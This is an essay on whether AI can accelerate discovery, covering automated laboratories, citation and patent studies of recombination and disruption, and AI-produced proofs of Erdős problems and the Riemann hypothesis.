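
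### Fewer tests, and more at once

People who expect a fast take-off reply that AI can also speed up testing, first by choosing experiments better so that fewer are needed. Self-driving laboratories, in which software picks each experiment and machines carry it out, provide some evidence. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and Kuo, 2025) reviewed studies of how many experiments these laboratories save compared with a reference method. In the median study, they needed one sixth as many, and the savings tended to grow with the number of variables. If ideas were instant and testing took one sixth as long, the ten-year project would take 16 months, making it 7.5 times as fast. That is close to a fast take-off, but most of these results come from materials research, and an experienced scientist may already do better than the reference method.

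Laboratories can also run experiments side by side. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples at a time and did 688 experiments in eight days. Doing them by hand, at half a day each, would have taken almost a year. Running experiments in parallel produces more results in a given time, but it doesn't shorten any single experiment.

The number of results may be what matters for the pace of discovery. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions Gustafson's law, a counterpart to Amdahl's law in which extra capacity is used to do more work in the same time. Suppose laboratories ran ten times as many ten-year projects at once. No project would finish early, but after ten years the results would arrive ten times as fast. This would take about ten times as much laboratory capacity, unless AI also reduced the resources each experiment needs. It would not help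 where each project depends on the one before, so five such projects in a row would still take 50 years.

### Simulations and robots

Simulation could replace some experiments, but it works best where scientists know the relevant laws well and can mislead them elsewhere. Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to build a model that searches for materials to capture carbon dioxide from the air. Agrawal and colleagues report that critics said the materials it picked would not bind the gas well enough. One of the researchers replied that the team had not set out to identify new materials conclusively. Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, argues that simulations introduce their own biases, so scientists still need real measurements to correct them. These measurements can be slow. For example, working out the structure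 of a single protein by crystallography might take months.

Robots can shorten the experiments that remain, partly because they work at night. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) argues that research often stalls while equipment waits for someone to analyze data or plan the next step, and that removing these waits could make discovery up to 100 times as fast. That figure is a projection, but some laboratories have reported large gains on narrow tasks:

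- At Yale, Anthropic's Claude controls the laser pulses that hit a rubidium atom and collects the data. One night's run can match a week of human work.
- A system called PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials brighter, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. It mixed the ingredients in tiny moving droplets.
- The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

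These speeds leave out the time people spend fixing the robots and checking their results, as the A-Lab shows. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the robots often stop until a graduate student wakes up and fixes the problem. In 2023 the lab's scientists reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days, but people took much longer to work out what it had found. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper later needed a correction.

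In biology, AI can already propose more hypotheses than robots can test. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a system searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast and, with new measurements, produced 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. The team chose hypotheses about five of the amino acids for testing, and people still did some of the physical work. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) identifies the system's robot as Eve, an older machine built for drug research, which the team had upgraded with language models and automated reasoning.

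Gains over a whole stage of research are smaller than gains on single tasks. *热点回应丨AI黑灯实验室，不止于“无人做实验”* (Zhang, 2026) reports on a visit to a drug company in Nanjing whose laboratory runs overnight with the lights off. The company says the work from confirming a drug target to refining a promising molecule now takes six to nine months instead of two to three years. That is about four times as fast, but it doesn't include the clinical trials that follow.

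Blekhman describes an even faster laboratory at Capable, a San Francisco start-up that announced in 2026 that it could go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the six parts of its system. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganizing the laboratory, not from the AI. The example supports the view that testing sets the pace, but it also shows that a company willing to pay for it can make some tests much faster. Capable gets early data from cells and mice in a day, but it would take far longer to learn whether a drug helps patients.

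## How much of past discovery was recombination

Faster testing helps only if there are ideas worth testing. If past breakthroughs were recombinations of existing knowledge, a machine that can only recombine could supply many such ideas. People rarely settle whether breakthroughs were recombinations by arguing about single cases, such as general relativity, so several teams have looked for patterns in millions of papers and patents.

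### Unusual pairs of journals

In 2013 Brian Uzzi and colleagues examined the reference lists of 17.9 million scientific papers. They assumed that a paper probably joins distant ideas if it cites two journals that other papers seldom cite together. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, explain how to calculate this for a single paper. List the journals it cites and form every possible pair. For each pair, count how often that year's papers cite the two journals together. Then let a computer shuffle the references among papers many times, to see how often the pair would turn up by chance. The pair's score is:

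*z* = (actual count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

Suppose papers cite a certain sociology journal and a certain physics journal together 50 times in a year. If shuffling gives an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, the score is −3, which makes the pair unusual. Two sociology journals would probably score well above zero. A paper that cites five journals has ten pairs and so ten scores. Uzzi's team used the low end of a paper's scores to measure its novelty and the middle score to measure how conventional it was.

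The most successful papers had mostly very conventional pairs and a few unusual ones. They were about twice as likely as the average paper to become highly cited. This suggests that joining distant ideas works best for people who also know one field well.

### Two centuries of patents

Patents give a closer view of an invention's parts, because examiners label them. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues studied the codes that the US Patent Office assigned to inventions from 1790 to 2010. Each code stands for a technological capability that contributes to what is new in the invention. Code 505/160, for example, covers measuring or testing with superconductors that work above 30 kelvin (about −243 °C). The number before the slash identifies one of 474 broad classes, which together contain about 161,000 codes.

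Anyone can apply the method to a patent by looking up its codes. A new patent with codes A and B refines an existing combination if earlier patents have also had both. If A and C have both been used before but never together, a patent with both combines old parts in a new way. A patent adds a new part if it has a code that no earlier patent had.

About 77% of the patents had at least two codes. Nearly half had only one in the nineteenth century, but that share has fallen to about 12%. Roughly 60% of patents introduced a new combination of codes and 40% reused an old one, and this ratio hardly changed in almost two hundred years. The number of codes grew in step with the number of patents until about 1870, after which new codes became much rarer. The Patent Office has granted well over 6.5 million patents, so even if every code had first appeared in a different patent, fewer than one patent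 in 40 would have introduced a new code.

This is the best evidence that a machine limited to recombination could go far, at least in technology. But the count gives every code equal weight, and a few of them matter a great deal. Code 505/160, for example, would have been useless before 1986, when Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found the first superconductor that worked above 30 kelvin. The dates are also hard to interpret, because when examiners create a code, they add it to every earlier patent that fits. A code therefore first appears on the earliest patent that fits its description, which may date from long before anyone saw the invention as a separate kind of technology. And the Patent Office does not grant patents for theories of nature, so the record leaves out most of the discoveries people have in mind when they call creativity a bottleneck.

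### Surprising papers and outsiders

*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) covers 19.9 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. It measures the surprise in a paper's contents (its subject keywords) separately from the surprise in its context (the journals it cites).

Their model learns from earlier papers how strongly each keyword belongs to various themes and how popular it is. It uses this to calculate how likely a paper's combination of keywords is, and a paper counts as more surprising when its combination is less likely. The calculation multiplies the keywords' shares in each theme, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the keywords' popularity. Suppose there are two themes, and keyword A belongs 90% to the first and 10% to the second, B 80% and 20%, and C 10% and 90%.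 Before popularity is included, A and B together score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while A and C score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If all three are equally popular, the model predicts that A will appear with B about four times as often as with C.

Most research was predictable. Given a real set of keywords from the following year and a random set, the model picked the real one at least 95% of the time. But surprising papers were more likely to be hits, which Shi and Evans defined as papers among the 10% most cited of their year. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising contexts were about four times as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising contents about twice as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were most surprising in both ways were hits.

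Many of these papers came from outsiders. Papers whose authors published far from their usual field were up to 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits, and distance from the usual field predicted success better than a varied career or a mixed team did. An AI system trained on the literature of every field could in principle bring outside knowledge to any of them.

A machine that produced surprising combinations in bulk can't be expected to have the same success rate, because Shi and Evans had only published papers to work with, and scientists and reviewers had already thrown out most of the bad combinations. The model also describes every paper as a set of existing keywords, so it could not represent a new concept that had no keyword yet. The study therefore shows which combinations succeed, but it assumes that papers are combinations.

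### Light bulbs and candles

Li, Lin and Wu (2024) argue in *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?* that breakthroughs come from competition between ideas. A light bulb replaces a candle because it does the same job better, so nobody would invent something by combining the two. A microwave oven with a built-in television would be a new combination, but it would replace neither ovens nor televisions.

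To measure replacement, they use the *disruption index*, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith developed for patents. It depends on what later papers cite:

*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ)

- *N*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- *N*ⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- *N*ₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

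If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both the paper and its references, and 20 cite only the references, the index is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. A score near 1 means later scientists stopped citing the older work. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. The 2001 draft of the human genome, which scientists usually cite along with earlier work, scores −0.005.

Li and colleagues then measured the distance between the research fields each paper cited. Across 34.8 million articles, papers that drew on more distant fields tended to be less disruptive, in every discipline and period and for teams of every size. 48% of disruptive papers were in the same field as their most influential reference, 24 times the share expected by chance.

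The 48% is weaker evidence than it looks, since ordinary papers also mostly cite their own field. Their 2025 paper makes a better comparison by allowing for a shared field, and still finds that disruptive papers tend to be close in topic to their most-cited reference. The team also compared early and final versions of 3,382 papers and found that broadening a paper made it less disruptive. But authors usually add references when they revise. A longer list gives later papers more chances to cite something on it, which lowers the disruption score even if the ideas haven't changed.

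These results seem to contradict those of Uzzi's team and of Shi and Evans because the studies define success differently. Unusual combinations attract more citations but score lower on disruption. *Breaking down the relationship between disruption scores and citation counts* finds that the most-cited papers in physics and computer science tend to be among the less disruptive.

It is also doubtful that a high score always means replacement. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, list breakthroughs that scientists or the editors of *Nature* had singled out, along with each paper's most-cited reference. The last column below is a judgment from the history of each field, not part of their data:

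| Breakthrough | Most-cited reference | *D* | Did it replace the older work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double helix of DNA (1953) | Pauling and Corey's triple helix | 0.96 | Yes |
| Turing machine (1937) | Gödel's incompleteness theorems | 0.71 | Only in part, since the theorems still stand |
| Simulated annealing (1983) | The Metropolis algorithm | 0.29 | No, it uses the algorithm |
| First planet found around a sun-like star (1995) | A survey of double stars | 0.21 | No |

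Simulated annealing is a way of solving problems such as how to lay out a computer chip. Its inventors took a method that physicists used to simulate atoms in a hot material and applied it to engineering. Simulated annealing appears on a list of disruptive breakthroughs, even though it is a recombination across distant fields.

An invention can involve both recombination and replacement, because recombination describes where an idea came from and replacement describes what happened afterward. The light bulb replaced the candle, and Youn and colleagues list it as a combination of electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb. Li and colleagues accept that all creative thinking involves some recombination, but their evidence is against the narrower belief that joining more distant fields leads to bigger breakthroughs. If they are right, AI might gain more from finding the weak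 points in a field's main ideas than from looking for links across all of science.

*Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) also reports that new methods are more often disruptive than new theories. This would weaken the case for a creativity bottleneck, since a method may need no new theory. But the disruption index may favor methods because scientists in many fields cite a laboratory technique as a tool, without citing the papers behind it.

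### Is science becoming less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that disruption scores had fallen for decades across about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Li and colleagues treat this as evidence against the theory of recombinant growth, since the supply of ideas to combine kept growing without a matching rise in breakthroughs. Weitzman's version of the theory can explain this, because in his model the cost of developing ideas eventually limits progress.

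Holst, Algaba and colleagues doubted the decline itself in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024). A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because it has no references for later papers to cite as well. A fault in plotting software had omitted 972,161 papers that scored 1 from a chart in the *Nature* article, although they were still in the analysis. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. They then checked 100 papers that a similar database listed as having no references, and found that 93 did have some. They concluded that scores had fallen mostly because record-keeping had improved.

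Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that this second database was much worse than theirs. It had about three times the proportion of papers without references, and it included editorials, *For Dummies* guides and books by Dr. Seuss. The database used for the *Nature* article contained 48 of the critics' 100 papers and had recorded references for 45 of them. After allowing for papers without references, Park and colleagues still found that the average score fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That drop is small on a scale from −1 to 1, but it is nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

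The reply makes it unlikely that missing references explain the whole decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote the paper, however. Many of the studies also use some version of the same index, so they could share its faults. Studies that don't rely on citation data are more persuasive. One analyzed the wording of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

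Even if the decline is real, it may not mean fewer breakthroughs. One study found that the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. That number matters more than the share for the pace of discovery. But it took a far larger workforce to produce the same number, which also fits the finding that ideas are getting harder to find.

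A more basic objection is that the index may not measure innovation at all. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) examined data from another study and found that Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of papers with positive scores, at 57.5% and 56%, compared with 26.9% for China. They suggest that the index may reflect the habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or a preference for citing local work. A paper can score 0.33 based on three later papers.

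Scientists tend to agree with the index about famous cases. Li and colleagues asked 20 researchers to name disruptive papers, and the average score of the papers they named was in the top 2%. But a measure can rank celebrated papers highly and still mislead about ordinary ones. In October, Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues published a plan, *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index* (2026), to ask thousands of immunologists which discoveries were revolutionary and compare their answers with the scores.

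### When everything counts as a combination

The philosopher Paul Thagard analyzed 100 scientific discoveries and 100 inventions and described every one as a combination. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, cites this as evidence that creativity is combinatorial. The perfect score is a reason to doubt that evidence. Any theory that people can write down uses words or symbols they already had, so someone who knows the answer can always list its parts. The equivalence principle becomes a combination of "gravity" and "acceleration", and natural selection a combination of "variation", "inheritance" and "scarcity". By this standard, every possible discovery would count as a recombination, so the claim can't help us judge what a machine can do.

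Some writers build the answer into the definition. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, follows a long tradition of defining innovation as recombination. Simonton admits that descriptions of creativity as combinatorial are usually too loose to explain anything. He tries to fix this by defining how creative a combination is:

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

Here *p* is how likely the idea was to occur to the scientist at the start, *u* is how useful it proves, and *v* is how much the scientist already knew about its usefulness. An unlikely idea (*p* = 0.2) that works well (*u* = 0.8) and began as a hunch (*v* = 0.5) scores 0.32. The formula separates creative combinations from routine ones, but it includes no test for whether an idea is a combination at all.

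A test of whether discoveries were recombination is useful only if some discoveries could fail it. Patent codes provide such a test, because examiners sometimes have to add a code for an invention that the existing codes do not cover. But a new code does not always mean a new theory. Bednorz and Müller found their superconductor by working through known kinds of metal oxide, which is recombination at the level of chemistry, and it still needed a new category.

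Another method is to look for new concepts in the text. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* separates *novelty*, an unusual combination of existing topics, from *originality*, the first appearance of a concept, theory or method. In 2015, Sarah Kaplan and Keyvan Vakili tried something similar, using software to group 2,384 nanotechnology patents by vocabulary. The patents that started new topics were more likely to come from a search within one field than from combining distant fields. However, new words can describe old ideas, and a search for new vocabulary would probably miss Kolmogorov and Sinai's work on random processes, because they kept the word "entropy" and changed its definition.

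The strictest test of whether a discovery was recombination would fix the ingredients and the rules for combining them before anyone looks at the answer. Swanson's fish oil hypothesis passes easily, because it followed from published findings by a simple rule for linking two literatures. General relativity is harder to judge, because whether the physics and mathematics of 1907 were enough depends on whether the rules allow a familiar fact to be treated as a basic principle. A rule that loose would also allow a huge number of useless theories, so the test would have to count how many candidates the rules produce for each good one. That number matters for AI because it determines how much testing a recombining machine would need.

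### What references leave out

None of these records shows how a scientist got an idea. Alan Turing's paper on computation cited seven standard works of mathematics and logic, and Li and colleagues present it as a breakthrough that did not come from combining distant fields. But Turing modeled his machine on a human clerk, and a list of references doesn't show that. The paper could have combined logic with office work or created a new concept, and its citations are consistent with either.

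Scientists also choose references with readers in mind. Shi and Evans found that scientists cite journals similar to the one they are publishing in about five times as heavily as distant ones, probably to seem relevant to reviewers. A scientist who got an idea from a distant field might therefore not cite that field. Some important papers, including the one in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen described what physicists now call quantum entanglement, have no references, so they have no pairs of journals to score.

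Private records can fill some of these gaps. Historians know how close Einstein came to the right equations in 1912 and 1913 because one of his notebooks survives. Few discoveries are documented this well, and nobody has used these records to estimate what share of major breakthroughs needed a concept that recombination could not supply.

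## What AI proofs show: known results, new combinations or new concepts

AI proofs leave better evidence of where an idea came from than citations do, because developers sometimes publish the prompt, the model's written reasoning and every step of the argument. Mathematicians can compare these with the earlier literature and ask whether a model retrieved its answer, recombined known methods or formed a new concept. In October 2025, models had retrieved their answers. By the summer of 2026, they were recombining known methods. Nobody is sure yet which of the three explains the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November.

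### Solutions that were already in print

The mathematician Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogs the problems Paul Erdős posed. The site lists a problem as open when Bloom knows of no solution, though one may have been published. In October 2025 a senior OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom found that the model had searched the literature and located published solutions that the site had missed. He called the announcement a dramatic misrepresentation, and the executive's post disappeared within days, according to vzocca's *A Discovery by Accident?*.

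This was retrieval, which was useful because Erdős had scattered his problems over more than 1,000 papers. Retrieval is also easy to mistake for a new proof. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price thought that Christmas that GPT-5.2 had solved Problem 333. Within hours another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. On January 4 the pair had a solution to Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier one. The same month a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems from the site. It had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so most of its successes were retrieval.

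That January, Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science team, said "I don't think models are there yet" in an interview summarized in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries* (2026). The headline is broader than his remark, because the full passage, which a reader posted, shows that he was talking about game-changing discoveries. He added that AI could speed up science without an "Einstein-level reimagining of an entire field". The statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy said that in his experience the models mainly combined existing results, sometimes incorrectly.

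By May, AI models were combining known results well. According to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers gave the model some open questions about the possible sizes of sets of sums. In 17 minutes it improved one bound from exponential to quadratic by replacing one component of an existing proof with a better one that specialists in combinatorics already knew. For an input of 20, that is roughly the difference between a million and 400. A harder version of the question took about an hour. Isaac Rajagopal, the student whose work the model had built on, called its key idea "completely original" and said he would have been proud to find it after a week or two. But he also said the model had used methods similar to his own. An idea can therefore be new to everyone and still stay within an existing approach,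 which Boden called exploratory creativity.

### The unit distance problem

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with unit spacing, every point away from the edge has four neighbors one unit away. Each pair contains two points, so the grid has about 2*n* such pairs.

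A finer grid does better. If the spacing is 1/5, a point three steps across and four steps up is exactly one unit away, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point then has 12 others at a distance of one. The count triples again whenever the spacing takes in another prime of the right kind, meaning one that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 13 or 17:

| Spacing of the grid | Points exactly one unit from a given point | Pairs among *n* points, if *n* is large |
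|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | About 2*n* |
| 1/5 | 12 | About 6*n* |
| 1/65 | 36 | About 18*n* |
| 1/1,105 | 108 | About 54*n* |

But finer grids need far more points. Going from a spacing of 1/65 to 1/1,105 triples the number of neighbors but takes 289 times as many points to fill the same area, and larger primes require an even greater increase. Erdős showed that the best grids give about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, but the best proven upper limit is much higher, at about *n*^(4/3).

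OpenAI's model found arrangements of *n* points with *n*^(1 + ε) pairs at distance one, where ε is a positive number that stays fixed as *n* grows. The construction uses algebraic number theory. If points in the plane are treated as complex numbers, the square grid consists of numbers such as 2 + *i*. These belong to a *number field*, a system made by adding the solutions of an equation, here *x*² = −1, to the fractions. In this field the prime 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and each prime that splits gives extra ways to build steps of length one. The field has degree 2 because the equation contains a square. In a field of higher degree, a prime can split into more factors, which gives even more ways to build these steps.

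Earlier mathematicians had kept the field fixed and varied other things, but the model let the field's degree grow without limit. Its written reasoning included the idea that the enormous degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". As an invented example, suppose each increase in degree multiplies the points needed by 100 and the neighbors of each point by 1.07. However many times the degree increases, the number of pairs grows like *n*^1.015, where *n* is the number of points, so the gain never fades as it does on a grid.

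To make this work the model needed results that others had proved for different purposes, which vzocca lists:

- The Golod–Shafarevich theorem guarantees endless towers of number fields in which a measure of complexity, the root discriminant, stays bounded. This keeps the number of points under control.
- A technique associated with Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh deals with the fact that not every combination of prime factors corresponds to an actual number in the field. The combinations fall into classes, and if there are more combinations than classes, two must share one. Dividing one of those by the other gives a genuine number.
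- Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to build towers in which infinitely many primes split. The model used only a weaker version, and people added the stronger one afterward.

Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a simplified version with their comments. Bloom, one of the nine, explained why people had missed it in remarks reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The AIs are “One of Us”*. Someone had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory (an advanced part of number theory) to see that existing theorems would complete the proof. If one expert in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. This is another example of the burden of knowledge, which limited the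 model less than it limits people.

The result was therefore recombination, although letting the degree grow, when earlier attempts had kept it fixed, could count as a change of rule on a generous reading of Boden. The change needed no new concept, since mathematicians already had fields of every degree. Bloom noted that the proof introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which many had expected a proof of the conjecture to require. Vzocca contrasts it with Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on a related distance problem, which did introduce such tools.

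Experts still thought highly of the proof. According to ScienceAlert, Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Daniel Litt called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found interesting in itself. Gowers also thought that an expert could have found the proof with a few hints, several of them no more specific than "look it up".

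Vzocca reads the result less generously, as a lucky product of the same process that makes models invent birthdays and citations. Vzocca argues that the model could not tell a valid combination from an invalid one, so the nine mathematicians supplied the judgment. But the model produced the whole proof in a single run, which Vzocca concedes and which does not fit well with this argument. The essay's better point is that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many other runs had failed. One success in ten thousand attempts would look much more like luck than one in ten.

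Others soon built on the result. Will Sawin, another of the nine, worked out an explicit exponent of about 1.014, though the gain appears only when the number of points has millions of digits. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then applied related techniques to another of Erdős's conjectures, that any set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. For example, 1, 2, 3 and 4 give seven different sums and nine different products (counting a number paired with itself), while 1, 2, 4 and 8 give ten sums and only seven products. They found sets of real numbers in which both counts grow more slowly than the conjecture allows, but the version for whole numbers remains open. A combination can evidently lead to further results, as people expect a new idea to, because other researchers learn from it which fields to connect.

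### Gowers on what the models were good at

On August 1 OpenAI announced ten more results from an unreleased model called Astra. They included the first example of a *non-sofic group*, a structure that specialists had sought for years, and a much larger lower bound for a family of Ramsey numbers, which measure how big a network can get before a certain pattern has to appear in it. The computing used to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices, according to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

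Less than two weeks later, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) looked for what such results had in common and found that most of the famous ones were examples or counterexamples. A model had produced an object with some property, rather than proving that every object has it. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about systems of polynomials.

Gowers suspected that models' success with counterexamples came from their way of working rather than a special ability, since nearly all mathematical research involves finding something. Even proving a universal statement may require finding an intermediate property from which it follows. A model can draw on a vast number of standard arguments and make many failed attempts, so it does best where the right method is to try many ideas, none especially novel, until one succeeds. Some ways of looking for examples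 suit this very well, such as going through a stock of familiar objects or picking one at random and showing that it probably works. Others depend on noticing whether an attempt is getting closer. For example, a mathematician may leave most features of an object undecided and fix them one at a time as the proof requires, or make a guess, see why it fails and adjust it.

His evidence was mostly the reaction of experts. They were amazed at first, then looked at a proof closely and decided that a suitable specialist could have found it with the right small hint. Their reaction is informative but not decisive, since many human proofs also look easy afterward.

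Gowers thought the models lacked a "nose" for progress. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, he often got the reply that it had reduced the question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after five such reductions had produced no result. Poor judgment of this kind could matter in long proofs, where speed can't make up for it. If a proof takes six steps with ten options at each, there are a million paths, which a computer can search. At twenty steps there are 10^20, too many to search, but a mathematician who could safely discard eight of the ten options at each step would have only about a million left.

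Gowers thought models might have trouble learning this judgment because published proofs leave out the dead ends that came before them, but he did not rule out that they would have it within a year or two. An AI proof would convince him that models had this judgment if it surprised him as much as the 2016 solution to the cap-set problem, and if its method was hard to stumble on but seemed natural in hindsight. The problem is to find how many points someone can choose in a grid of many dimensions, three points wide in each, without putting three in a line. The 2016 solution gave a far better bound than earlier ones, by a method unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and other mathematicians rushed to find out what else the method could do.

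*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay published that month on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, reached a similar view. It sorts the results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, and finds no case in which AI had built a substantial new conceptual framework. The essay does not treat recombination as trivial, and counts choosing a direction and seeing an unexpected connection as forms of creativity. Its authors guessed that AI would develop the creativity to build new frameworks "sooner rather than later". Even the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", as The Algorithmic Bridge quotes him.

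### The results of October

In his August post, Gowers argued that models were not yet better than people at all of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would let them produce far more results. Many more results came on October 6, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems across algebra, geometry, logic and probability.

The release partly answered vzocca's question about failures. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9% of them. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), each solution took as much computing as about three hours of reasoning by a public model, and most came from a single prompt. A system that combined known ideas blindly would be very unlikely to solve one in eleven problems this hard, so luck alone is no longer a good explanation, although the figure does not show how well the model can tell its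 good proofs from its bad ones. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) adds that OpenAI did not say which problems the model had failed to solve, so nobody could check whether those were the ones that needed new theories. OpenAI published Lean code for 127 of the solutions and the model's reasoning for only ten. Three of the manuscripts without Lean code were soon withdrawn.

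The result that most impressed number theorists was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the prime numbers to the points where the zeta function equals zero. The zeros that matter lie in a strip of the complex plane between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that they all lie on the line at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region at the edge of the strip that narrowed with height. Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* explains that the model excluded zeros from a margin of constant width, covering everything beyond 7/8 at any height. A second manuscript used another method to exclude zeros beyond 11/12.

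The position of the zeros limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below *x*. If no zero lies beyond 7/8, the error is at most about *x*^(7/8), ignoring smaller factors. For *x* = 10^24, that limit is about 10^21. If the full hypothesis is true, the limit falls to about 10^12, a billion times smaller.

This *quasi-Riemann* result is hard to fit into the pattern that Gowers saw in August, because it is a statement about every zero at every height and no single clever example could have proved it. But it does fit the view that AI recombines existing ideas. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford, who had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime, told reporters that the proof "uses a lot of things that people had toyed with". Hindustan Times reports his view that people may have lacked the courage, the foresight or the mental capacity to put them together.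 Earlier techniques by Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł contributed to the work, according to a Georgia Tech account cited in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026).

Keating's remark changes the meaning of "just recombination". The work in May required an unlikely mix of expertise, but an expert with a few hints could have done the rest. In October, it may have required combining more parts than any person can. Gowers had also raised his estimate of AI by then. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports his view that AI had gone within a year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to near that of a top researcher.

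Mathematicians were less happy about what they could learn from such proofs. In September OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Two weeks later James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page proof, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting. An unreadable proof is also hard to classify, because it may contain a new concept that nobody has recognized.

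### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions and which Keating calls vastly more important. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that the code proves the original hypothesis without extra assumptions.

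Anthropic reported that an earlier attempt by Claude in August failed to prove the hypothesis but produced another, unintended new result. That result extended ideas that mathematicians had already published. Alpöge says the main effort began on October 6. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he and Claude first tried existing methods, turned to the distribution of primes on October 20, broke through on November 15 by combining several methods, and proved the generalized hypothesis a day later.

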